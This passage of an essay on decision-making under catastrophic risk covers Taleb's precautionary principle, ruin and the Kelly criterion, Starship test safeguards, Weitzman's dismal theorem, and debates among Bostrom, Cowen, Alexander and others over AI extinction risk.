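Taleb called the rule optimal in an earlier draft of the essay, but in the published version he says only that it is almost always best. Even that may be too strong. He claims that putting a large stake in a single trial has a lower expected return than spreading it over many. In the earlier example of the thousand projects, the payoff grew in proportion to the money invested, so the expected return was the same either way. The claim holds when each extra dollar put into the same project adds less to the expected return than the one before. Splitting a budget can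 also go too far, because some projects, such as clinical trials, need a minimum amount of money to run at all.

Critics have compared this strategy to buying lottery tickets. Taleb replies that lottery tickets are overpriced and have a known maximum prize, while the gains from research have no known upper limit. But a trial with no upper limit on its gains can still be overpriced. If x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the payoff max(x, 0) has no upper limit, yet a trial that costs more than 0.4 loses money on average.

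### What happens when the floor gives way

The payoff max(x, 0) has a perfect floor, since even the worst outcome costs nothing. Now suppose that the floor holds only down to −4, and that any outcome below −4 costs 100. The average payoff becomes:

0.4σ − 100 × (the chance that x is below −4)

| Standard deviation | Chance of an outcome below −4 | Average payoff with a perfect floor | Average payoff if the floor fails below −4 |
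|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 2,300 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 260 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 0.80 | −1.48 |

More spread still raises the average payoff at first, but the average peaks near a standard deviation of 1.2 and turns negative at about 1.6. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 doubles the ordinary gains but makes the disaster about 700 times as likely.

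People who run the trials may not notice the turning point. At a standard deviation of 1.5, someone who runs 100 trials has a 68% chance of seeing no disaster. Their average gain would then be about 0.6, higher than at any smaller spread, which would seem to justify increasing the spread further.

The bell curve is also a favorable assumption, because its thin tails make extreme outcomes rare. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of fat tails, can be scaled to have the same average of 0 and standard deviation of 1. An outcome below −4 then happens about once in 320 trials instead of once in 32,000, and the average payoff falls from 0.40 to 0.01.

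The value of variance therefore depends entirely on the payoff. With a standard deviation of 2 on the bell curve, a person who can discard every loss gains 0.80 on average. On average, someone who keeps both gains and losses breaks even, and someone who bears the losses while others take the gains loses 0.80. Anyone who argues for more variance has to explain what happens to the losses and who bears them.

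Taleb's more technical work allows for such mixed payoffs. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022) notes that most payoffs in finance are convex only over a certain range, beyond which they become linear or concave. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (2012), Taleb and the mathematician Raphael Douady define fragility as how much the expected losses beyond a chosen threshold grow as the bad outcomes spread out. With the threshold at −4, the project in the table is very fragile, even though its payoff is convex everywhere above that point.

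In a letter to Nature, *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, Taleb suggests a simpler test. He says it is enough to find out whether harm accelerates as shocks get bigger, without knowing an object's history or the odds of rare events. In the example, outcomes of −1, −2 and −3 cause no harm, so an engineer who tested only those shocks would find no acceleration and call the project safe. The test works only if the tested shocks go past the point where the floor fails, or if the engineer already knows where that point is.

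### Trials that fail together

Dividing a budget among many trials can itself provide a floor, since each failure then costs only a small part of the total. But this protection disappears if the trials fail together. Suppose a funder backs 100 projects, each with a 5% chance of losing 1 unit, and can survive up to 20 such losses. The expected loss is 5 units whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance of more than 20 losses is roughly 1 in 50 million, but if a shared cause makes either all the projects fail or none, the chance is 1 in 20.

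Partial dependence also removes much of the protection of the 1/N rule, because projects can fail for the same reason. If the outcomes of any two projects have a correlation of 0.25, the average result of 100 projects varies about as much as the average of four independent ones. Adding more such projects hardly helps, and the funder would do better to add a few that rely on different suppliers, methods or assumptions.

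### Safeguards that cut off only the losses

The third premise is that measures against bad outcomes also remove good ones. In the example, this depends on the measure. At a standard deviation of 2, the average payoff with the broken floor is −1.48. A regulator who can only limit the spread does best by reducing the standard deviation to about 1.2, which raises the average to 0.44. Repairing the floor instead raises the average to 0.80 without restricting the trials, and any further increase in spread then brings more gain. A safeguard that limits losses without blocking trials makes the payoff more convex.

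If the safeguard stops only nine disasters out of ten, without reducing the gains, the average is 0.57, which is still higher than the average under the best limit on spread.

An electrical fuse limits the loss from a failed design. It contains a thin wire that melts when the current gets too high, breaking the circuit before the cables in the wall overheat. The fuse doesn't affect the appliance at normal currents, so an inventor can plug in almost any design and lose at most the prototype and the fuse.

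Test ranges limit losses by keeping tests away from people. The US federal regulation *§ 91.305 Flight test areas* (eCFR) permits flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. It restricts where people test, whatever the design of the aircraft.

American rules for rocket launches are longer but follow a similar principle. Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* and the sections after it, expected casualties among the public must not exceed one per 10,000 launches, with separate limits for aircraft and for workers at neighbouring sites. The risk to any one member of the public must not exceed one in a million. Operators can meet these limits by keeping people out of areas debris could reach, or by fitting a system that ends the flight if the rocket strays too far. The limits protect other people and important property but leave the company free to risk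 its own rocket.

The rules even allow for planned failure. If a company and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree beforehand on what damage a test might cause, that damage doesn't count as a mishap, provided that nobody is killed or seriously injured, other people's property is unharmed and no hazardous debris leaves the agreed area. SpaceX used this exception in May 2025 on the ninth flight of Starship, its experimental rocket. According to *FAA requires SpaceX to investigate Starship Flight 9 mishap* (Wall, 2025), the company brought the booster down at a steeper angle than usual to increase drag, and lost it. The FAA required an investigation into the loss of the upper stage, which also broke up, but not into the loss of the booster.

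SpaceX builds similar safeguards into its tests. On the fifteenth flight, in November 2026, the booster was meant to return to the launch tower, where mechanical arms would catch it. International Business Times' *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits* reports that the booster automatically aborted the catch and headed out to sea, where its termination system destroyed it. The launch pad was undamaged, and the next day the tower caught an upper stage for the first time.

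### How cleanly real rules cut

Aaron Wildavsky stated the reply to this argument well in a radio interview with Phillips, *Aaron Wildavsky*. He said that the same objects usually have both good and bad effects. A potato's skin, for example, contains both vitamins and the poison that protects it from predators, so nobody can order officials to choose only the good effects. Wildavsky used the phrase "trial without error" for a policy that permits no trial until someone has guaranteed that it will do no harm.

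In his potato example, though, the harm is easier to separate from the benefit than he suggests. He says the poison makes people very ill only rarely, when potatoes rot and it accumulates. A cook who throws out the rotten ones avoids much of the danger and loses few of the vitamins.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue more strongly in *Risk and Safety* that prevention works only if people know what harm to expect, how probable it is and how to stop it without making matters worse, and that such knowledge is often impossible to get. A fuse requires less knowledge, because the electrician who fits it need not predict which appliance will fail, when or why. But somebody had to know that high currents start fires, and the fuse protects against little else. A 13-ampere fuse won't save a person from electrocution, since a tenth of an ampere through the chest can kill.

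Safeguards can also fail. On Starship's first flight, in 2023, the rocket left its planned path and its safety system issued a destruct command, but according to the FAA it broke up only after an "unexpected delay". In January 2025 the seventh flight exploded near busy air routes. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026), in *We're Too Close to the Debris*, identified 21 planes that appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger zone. The debris damaged none of them, but KEYT reported that a piece struck a car on the island of South Caicos. The eighth flight also exploded, in March, and FLYING's *FAA Approves SpaceX Starship Return to Flight With New Safety Considerations* counts 171 delayed departures and 28 diverted flights. The FAA reported one diversion and no delayed departures for the ninth flight, but the upper stage also flew for much longer, and the debris fell into the Indian Ocean.

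The same regime can stop trials that have harmed nobody. On Starship's twelfth flight, on May 22, 2026, the booster failed to light all its engines for the return and hit the water hard. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) quotes the FAA as saying there were no reports of injury or damage to public property, but the agency barred another launch until SpaceX had completed an investigation. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case on July 13, more than seven weeks after the flight. SpaceX would have needed some of that time to find the fault anyway, so the rule itself probably caused less than seven weeks of delay. The advance exception can't fully solve this problem, because a company can request it only for failures it has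 thought of, and engineers may learn the most from unexpected ones.

Wildavsky is therefore right that few rules leave the successes untouched, and the slow approval of medical devices is a more serious example. But an imperfect rule can still be worth having. Suppose that the standard deviation is 2 and a crude rule cancels every result beyond 4 in either direction. It removes the disasters and about 14% of the gains, leaving an average of 0.69. The rule would remove more of the gains if they had a fatter tail. If one trial in 1,000 brought half of them, as in Taleb's example, a rule that blocked that trial would leave an average of only 0.40. This is still far better than the average of −1.48 without any rule, because each disaster in the example subtracts 100. If each subtracted 10 instead, the average without any rule would be 0.57, and the rule that halved the gains would lower it.

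These comparisons average the loss from a disaster against the gains from other trials, which assumes that whoever loses 100 can carry on to the next trial.

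## Ruin: when one loss ends all further trials

A gambler who loses $100 out of $1,000 can play again, but one who loses the whole $1,000 can't, however good the next bet would have been. Probability theorists call ruin of this kind an absorbing barrier, a state that a process can't leave once it enters. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) uses this idea to explain why extinction differs from other disasters.

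Whether a loss counts as ruin depends on whose trials it ends. A failed startup can ruin its founder while the fund that backed it keeps investing, and if the fund goes bankrupt, the rest of the industry continues. The fourth premise of the argument for variance is that society can recover from failed trials, which can hold however many firms go bankrupt but not if a trial causes extinction.

### How small risks add up

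If every trial carries the same independent chance p of ruin, the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point along the way is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined. The average number of ruinous outcomes in 10,000 trials would be one, but some series would contain several and 37% would contain none. Taleb and colleagues conclude that "one-off" risks of ruin are deceptive, because someone who survives one has the same reason to accept the next and will eventually go bust with probability 1.

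The number of trials must include those of everyone who could cause the ruin. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from natural disasters is below 1 in 870,000. At exactly that risk, humanity would have an even chance of surviving for about 600,000 years. If 1,000 laboratories each added a risk of the same size, that period would fall to about 600 years. If the number of laboratories also grew by 1% a year, it would fall to about 190 years, according to a calculation in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017).

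### One gambler's future and the average of many

Suppose a coin toss either raises a gambler's wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, with equal chance. The average wealth of a large group of gamblers grows by 5% a toss. But a win and a loss together multiply a gambler's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so a single gambler typically loses about 5% a toss. After 100 tosses, gamblers who started with $100 have about $13,150 on average, because the few who won unusually often hold most of the money. The median gambler has 52 cents, and only 14% are ahead.

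*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) describes such games as non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many players differs from what one player experiences over a long time. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) remarks that using the group average amounts to assuming infinitely many parallel universes.

Groups can sometimes earn the average return by pooling their results. If the gamblers shared all their wealth equally after every toss, each would gain almost the full 5%. A venture fund does something similar by holding many startups. Humanity can't pool its losses this way because it has no other civilisations to share them with.

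### The Kelly rule and Alexander's casino

The gambler can turn this game into a profitable one by staking less. In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. As Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin*, explains, gamblers know the rule as "edge over odds". If a bet wins with probability π and pays O dollars for each dollar staked, the share of wealth to stake is:

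(π × O − (1 − π)) / O

The top line is the average profit per dollar staked. In the coin game, a loss takes only 40% of the stake, and the corresponding formula gives a share of 25%. A gambler who stakes a quarter of their wealth on each toss gains about 0.6% a toss in the long run instead of losing 5%.

In 2023 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander applied Kelly's rule to civilisation. He imagined a casino visitor with $1,000 who can bet any amount each day at double or nothing, with a 75% chance of winning. Visitors who stake everything on each of five days end up with about $7,600 on average, but 24% of them hold $32,000 and the other 76% are broke. After 50 such bets, about one visitor in 1.8 million would still have any money.

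Under Kelly's rule, visitors stake half their money on each bet. After five bets, they have about $3,050 on average, the median visitor has about $2,530, and nobody is broke. The table compares growth at different stakes.

| Share staked each time | Growth of the group average per bet | Long-run growth for one player per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 8% |
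| 90% | 45% | −9% |
| 100% | 50% | ruin |

The group's average wealth grows faster as the stake rises, all the way up to 100% of each player's money, where a single loss wipes the player out. One player's long-run growth is highest when they stake half their money and turns negative when they stake more than about 84%.

Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets that society should nearly always take, because most of them risk only part of what it has. Leaded petrol, ozone-destroying refrigerants and thalidomide did great harm, but society mostly recovered. A technology that could destroy the world puts everything at risk. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of turning out badly, they will probably suffer some accidents but live in safety and abundance. If any bad outcome would instead end the world, their chance of surviving all ten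 is 1 in 1,024.

He doesn't want to rule out such bets for ever. Even the first vaccination, he says, carried a minuscule chance of creating a germ that killed everybody, and he would find a world that never tried to build AI depressing. Kelly's rule can't help decide which of these bets to take. It maximises the average logarithm of wealth, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so it rejects any bet that could lose everything, whether the chance is one in a billion or one in two.

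A casino visitor can escape this problem by staking less, but engineers who reduce a technology's chance of ending the world from 50% to 1 in 1,000 are still staking the whole world. The analogy is therefore a good reason to divide stakes where possible, for example by testing a technology where its failure can't spread. Some of Alexander's readers similarly argued that Kelly's rule favours many small research bets that grow as long as they go well. That works if none of the small bets can cause ruin and if they reveal the dangers of the larger ones.

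### Whether the rule depends on a taste for safety

Economists object that Kelly's rule suits only people with logarithmic utility, for whom every doubling of wealth is worth the same. According to Whelan, Paul Samuelson opposed the rule so strongly that in 1979 he published a paper against it using only words of one syllable. *The Kelly Criterion* quotes Kelly's reason for using logarithms, which is that they add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Kelly had said that this reason had nothing to do with how a gambler values money.

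Both sides are right about different questions. Kelly's stake produces the fastest long-run growth, but a gambler may reasonably prefer slower growth with smaller losses, or a better chance of a huge win. Economists measure this preference with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. By Whelan's formula, a player of Alexander's game with a coefficient of 2 should stake 27%, and one with a coefficient of 0.5 should stake 80%. A popular shortcut, which divides Kelly's stake by the coefficient, would give 100% for the second player. Only a player with a coefficient of 0, who values every dollar equally, should stake everything.

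*Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* describes that player as betting everything at every opportunity, accepting ruin in most possible worlds in return for vast riches in a few. *kelly betting vs expectation maximization* adds that each bet maximises the player's average wealth, yet someone who never stops playing is certain to end with nothing. A defender can consistently say that this is the right policy for anyone with those preferences, but very few people value money that way.

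Some people do think about the world's welfare like this. *fermi paradox and the st petersburg paradox* quotes a conversation in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, about repeatedly staking the whole world on a favourable bet. Cowen suggested that such a player would gamble the world into nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that the player might instead reach "an enormously valuable existence".

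Taste for risk matters most when the stake is all or nothing. A player with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.5 values wealth by its square root. This player should accept a single chance to stake everything in Alexander's game, because the expected utility of the bet is 0.75 × √2, or about 1.06, compared with 1 for declining. A player with a coefficient above 1 should refuse at any odds short of certainty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide in a model of AI and growth. If the coefficient is above 1, a social planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner tolerates far more, and how much depends heavily on the growth AI brings. The objection about utility is therefore weak against Kelly's advice to gamblers, but strong against using that advice to forbid every bet that puts the world at risk.

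Caution can also come from a player's situation. In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied a player who has to stop if their wealth falls to a fixed threshold. In their main example, the player wins 55% of even bets, so the Kelly stake is 10% of wealth. The threshold is 100 units, and a player who hits it keeps only 10. For a version of the model in which wealth changes continuously, they proved that the best stake is always below Kelly's if the player could reach the threshold in the time available. An economist who didn't know about the threshold would think the player had become more averse to risk. Zhang and colleagues assume a player who maximises the logarithm of wealth, so their result doesn't answer Samuelson.

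They also found that a player close to the threshold should sometimes stake more than they would under Kelly's rule. If the player keeps 90 units after hitting the threshold, a bet that takes their wealth from 105 to 82 loses them only 15, and someone else bears the other 8. A company whose liability ends at bankruptcy has a similar reason to gamble, and so might a company whose worst failure would kill everyone who could sue it.

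### Refusing a technology is also a bet

Another reply to Alexander is that a society which refuses a technology outright is staking everything on the technology being bad. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes this argument about AI far more capable than humans. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing such AI to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient may die in surgery, but will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

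In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, if it doesn't kill them at once. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it raises their life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the break-even risk would be 33%.

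As with the all-in gambler, a few very good outcomes raise the average. At a risk of 97%, the average remaining life is 42 years, even though everybody dies immediately in 97 cases out of 100. Bostrom's fuller models account for the diminishing value of extra years and for progress in safety. In many of them, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also counts only the interests of people now alive. Ordinary deaths are ruin for the people who die, but the survivors can keep looking for cures, whereas extinction would end the search. Still, his argument refutes any rule that treats refusal as free of risk.

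### Harm and ruin in the 2014 paper

Taleb wrote the 2014 paper with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam of the New England Complex Systems Institute. It defends a version of the precautionary principle, the rule that anyone proposing an action suspected of causing severe public harm must first show that it is safe. Taleb and his coauthors would apply the principle only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin. Elsewhere they accept ordinary risk management, which weighs costs against benefits.

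| | Ordinary risk management | Precautionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | local and recoverable | systemic and irreversible |
| Causes | independent | interconnected |
| Tails | thin | fat |
| Origin | evolution or bottom-up tinkering | people, especially top-down engineering |
| Response | weigh costs and benefits on the evidence | avoid at all costs |

Only the first row distinguishes ruin from other harm, and the others are at best warning signs. An asteroid could wipe out humanity without any human engineering. A gambler who repeatedly bets $10 on a fair coin risks only thin-tailed losses, but will eventually go broke against an opponent with unlimited money.

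Taleb and colleagues also sort risks by tail and by exposure.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | safe | safe, but take calculated risks |
| Fat tails | safe, but manage risks rigorously | apply the precautionary principle |

This grid improves on the first table by separating fat tails from systemic harm, but it leaves out whether recovery is possible. The 2008 financial crash, for example, would fall in the last box, yet the world economy recovered. Anyone using the grid must therefore also ask whether the loss would be permanent. Taleb and colleagues use their approach to allow nuclear power on a small scale and to call for severe limits on genetically modified crops.

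Critics say that nothing is completely safe, so the precautionary principle would stop people from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that pedestrians look before they cross, and that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. They add that people can learn from a failure only if it is local enough to leave survivors.

### What happens if ruin costs infinitely much

Taleb and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis stops working when ruin is possible. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the time it lasts. Harm that lasts forever is then infinite, and it stays infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. Because they assume all possible gains are finite, no gain can outweigh even the smallest chance of ruin.

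If ruin counts as an infinite loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of it has the same infinite expected loss as an even chance. Suppose a government can build an asteroid deflection system that would reduce the chance of extinction from one in a million to one in a billion, including the risk that asteroids still get through or somebody misuses the system. The expected loss is infinite with or without the system, so comparing expected losses gives no reason to build it, even though it makes extinction 1,000 times less likely. Every real choice, including doing nothing, carries some chance of ruin, so no choice can be ranked above another by expected loss if ruin is treated as infinitely bad.

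Taleb and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by treating some risks as "practically of probability zero", because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years. Ignoring such risks is sensible, but any nonzero chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin for a gain of 1 unit implicitly values the future at less than a trillion units.

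They could instead rank choices by the chance of ruin and consider ordinary gains only to break ties. This would favour the asteroid system. But exact ties almost never happen, so the rule would require giving up any gain, however large, to reduce the chance of ruin by even one part in a trillion.

The harm from ruin may not be infinite. If humanity faced a constant extinction risk of one in a million a year, it could expect to last about a million more years, and losing those years would be an enormous but finite harm. A method that adds up harm over all future time should also add up lasting benefits, such as the deaths prevented every year by the eradication of smallpox. If both sums are infinite, subtracting one from the other gives no answer. Treating ruin as a very large but finite loss preserves most of what Taleb and colleagues want, because even a small chance of ruin can then outweigh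 large ordinary gains.

### When ruin is not inevitable

Their claim that repeated risks end in certain ruin also holds only if the risks don't shrink too quickly. If the first trial carries a 10% risk and each later trial carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81%. If the risks shrink more slowly, to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, ruin is eventually certain, although the chance of surviving 1,000 trials is still about 47%. Unless a single trial is certain to cause ruin, there is a chance of surviving for ever if and only if the sum of all the risks is finite. That sum is 20% in the first series and grows without limit in the second.

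Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this condition to technological growth. If existing technologies carry a yearly risk that never falls, a society that stops developing is certain to suffer a catastrophe eventually. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. Risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If more advanced technology would eventually make the world safe, faster growth reduces the total risk by shortening the dangerous period.

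The result changes if the danger comes from individual experiments. Speeding up a fixed series of experiments doesn't change their total risk, while stopping avoids the risk from those not yet run. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model also gives no reason to expect the yearly risk to fall. They add a reason by arguing that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In a December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero. That undermines the view that stagnation is safe, but it doesn't justify every technology, since a society can speed up vaccines without speeding up the tools for making germs.

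*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) combines two kinds of danger in a model of AI development, one from having powerful systems at all and the other from rapid jumps in capability. It adds up the risk at each moment into a total, H, and calculates the chance of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−H). It assumes a 75% chance if development continues at full speed, or an H of about 1.39, with half of H coming from each danger. Removing the jumps would reduce the chance to 50%, not 37.5%, because people who escape one danger are still exposed to the other. A pause stops the jumps, while safety research keeps reducing the danger from existing systems. One scenario assumes that a year of research cuts later risk to 36% of what it would have been. If every further year of a pause did the same, H would stay finite.

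### The thousand projects with a chance of ruin

In the earlier example of the thousand projects, screening out the 100 strangest reduces the funder's expected net gain from 1,000 to 100 units a round, because those projects contain the winner half the time. Now suppose that each of the strange projects also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending everything, including the funder, and that the other 900 are harmless.

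Without the screen, the chance of ruin is about 1% a round, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 70 rounds. The screen removes that 1% risk but reduces gains by 900 units a round, so it is worthwhile if the future is worth more than about 90,000 units. A funder who expects only a few more rounds should accept the risk, because there is little future to lose. If only these gains matter, working backwards from the last round shows that the funder should screen whenever more than about 230 rounds remain.

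The committee's judgement still matters. If the strange projects contained the winner only one time in ten, the screen would lose 100 units a round and would be justified once the future was worth about 10,000 units.

The funder might do better to make the strange projects safer. Suppose that spending 2 units per project on containment removed 99% of the danger. Containment would then cost 200 units a round and keep all the winners. It would be better than open funding if the future were worth more than about 20,000 units, and better than the screen unless the future were worth more than 7 million. Learning would help too. If it halved the danger after every round, the chance of surviving forever without any screen would be about 98%.

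If ruin counted as an infinite loss, the funder would have to reject all 100 strange projects, whatever their potential benefits. The funder would also have to reject the other 900 if each carried even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin. If the loss is finite, the funder can treat the two groups differently but must estimate the chance of ruin. If that chance were one in a million per strange project instead of one in 10,000, the original screen would be worthwhile only if the future were worth more than 9 million units.

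## How to decide when the chance of catastrophe is unknown

In the example of the thousand projects, the decision to screen out the strange ones depended on whether each had a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in a million chance of ending everything. Nobody can look up that probability for a new technology, because the event has never happened. Some writers conclude that a society should be more careful the less it knows, while others conclude from the same ignorance that it should go ahead.

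### Why ignorance can raise the chance of ruin

Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about a model call for more caution when ruin is possible. Someone who trusts a forecast less should expect a wider spread of outcomes around it, which fattens both tails. But survival depends only on the left tail, so a greater chance of great success doesn't offset a greater risk of ruin. On this view, a person who distrusts climate models should want more precaution about the climate.

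The argument holds even if the true spread is as likely to be narrower than expected as wider. In the earlier bell curve example, a disaster was an outcome below −4, which happened about once in 32,000 trials at a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an engineer doesn't know the standard deviation but thinks 0.5 and 1.5 are equally likely. The disaster almost never happens at 0.5 but happens once in 260 trials at 1.5, so the overall chance is about 1 in 520. That is about 60 times the original chance, even though the average standard deviation is still 1.

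Reducing variance lowers the chance of ruin only if ruin lies well out in the tail. If the average outcome were −5 and ruin meant anything below −4, the chance of ruin would be 84% at a standard deviation of 1 but only 69% at a standard deviation of 2. For the same reason, a patient who will almost certainly die without treatment has reason to prefer a treatment with unpredictable results.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk can also raise a society's chance of surviving for a long time. A society with a known 1% risk of ruin each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the average is the same, but the chance of surviving the century rises to 57%, because there is a 50% chance that the society faces no risk. This is Jensen's inequality again, since the chance of surviving n years at a yearly risk of p is (1 − p)^n, which is a convex function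 of p. The effect doesn't help someone deciding about the coming year, when the chance of ruin is 1% either way.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman took the argument about unknown spread to its limit in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2008). He considered how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in a future that climate change might ruin. The poorer people turn out to be, the more that unit is worth. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, its value quadruples each time consumption halves.

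Suppose first that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1. The chance that consumption halves at least eleven times is then about 170 times smaller than the chance that it halves at least ten times. As the losses get larger, their probability falls much faster than the value of an extra unit of future consumption rises, so the expected value of that unit is finite.

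In practice, economists have to estimate the standard deviation from limited data. When they average over all the values consistent with the data, they get the fat-tailed Student's t-distribution instead of a bell curve. With three degrees of freedom, going from ten halvings to eleven reduces the probability by only about a quarter, while the extra unit still becomes four times as valuable. Each further halving therefore adds roughly three times as much to the expected value as the previous one, so the sum has no limit. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything for a little protection against the worst outcomes.

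More data makes the tail thinner, but never as thin as a bell curve's. Weitzman writes that such a situation "can never be fully learned away", in a passage reproduced on the blog The Old Canard (2014).

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed with Weitzman in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) about how much the choice of distribution matters, but argued that the theorem's conditions often don't hold. One condition is that the harm from falling consumption has no upper limit. If consumption can't fall below some level, or if there is a limit to how bad a fall can be, the expected loss is finite.

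A floor on consumption solves less than it seems to. The table shows how much an extra unit of future consumption is worth, in units of today's consumption, for different floors. It uses the same t-distribution, scaled so that half of all outcomes leave consumption within about 8% of today's level.

| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Value of one extra future unit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 |
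| 1% | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 5.5 |
| 0.01% | 170 |
| no floor | infinite |

Nearly everybody would starve at either 0.1% or 0.01% of today's consumption, and no data could show which floor is right, yet the choice changes the answer about thirtyfold. Nordhaus's objection therefore removes the infinity, but the answer still depends on events that nobody has observed. He seems to have accepted this, since The Old Canard quotes his remark that data often "speak softly or not at all" about extreme events. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

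### The argument for going ahead

Guillaume Verdon thinks society is too chaotic for anyone to calculate the probability of doom, because small errors in chaotic systems grow exponentially. An error that doubles every month becomes about a million times as large in 20 months. In his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says anyone who could foresee society's path would be very rich from trading shares. He adds that a proper estimate of the probability would have to cover every possible future, while people mostly imagine the frightening ones because evolution favoured those who did.

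Chaos makes a system's exact path unpredictable, but many different paths can lead to the same end. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another, swings chaotically, yet friction always brings it to rest. Verdon also defends his fear of concentrated AI power by arguing that abuse of such power is much more probable than the disasters AI "doomers" describe, since history has many examples of it. He may be right, but this judgement contradicts his view that society is too chaotic for anyone to judge probabilities.

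Tyler Cowen made a more careful argument in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Nobody who saw the first printing presses or the first use of fossil fuels had any real idea of what would follow, and he thinks AI is no different. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely. He expects people to become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future that works.

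Cowen still supports work on making AI safe, and has funded some of it. But he rejects the comparison with boarding a plane that may not be able to land, because the passenger could stay at home. In his view, the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so staying in "ongoing stasis" is not an option. A society that holds back would face the same upheaval and might gain nothing from it.

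Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. To show the flaw, he imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what it was going to do, but hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

Alexander considers what else Cowen might mean. If extinction is only one of 100 scenarios, its probability could be 1%, but then anyone could lower the estimated danger from the starship by inventing more scenarios. If a danger's probability counts as zero until someone proves otherwise, doctors were right to dismiss human-to-human spread of the coronavirus in early 2020, before anyone had studied it. Alexander says people who lack proof have to make their best guess, and his was a 33% chance that AI causes human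 extinction.

Alexander is right that ignorance doesn't make an outcome safe, but he doesn't answer the stronger part of Cowen's case, the claim that there is no stable alternative. If going ahead and holding back are both radically uncertain, uncertainty alone favours neither, and the choice depends on which is more likely to end in ruin. Cowen's main worries about holding back are that America loses its dominance and that China leads in AI. He would have to explain how either could be as final as extinction.

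Cowen has also asked for better evidence. In April 2023, he asked GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper with a formal model showing that the risk is high (Marginal Revolution, 2023). More recently, he has challenged people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that their advice has mostly been to buy shares in AI companies, and that it has made money. People who fear extinction from AI expect it to become extremely powerful first, just as the optimists do. Share prices would be little help in settling their disagreement, since no investor could collect on a bet that everybody dies.

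### What each side assumes at the start

With so little direct evidence, much depends on the prior, the probability a person starts from before looking at the details. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that because humanity has never gone extinct, any estimate should start from zero. Taken literally, this would mean that no evidence could raise the estimate, because under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, a prior of exactly zero always stays at zero.

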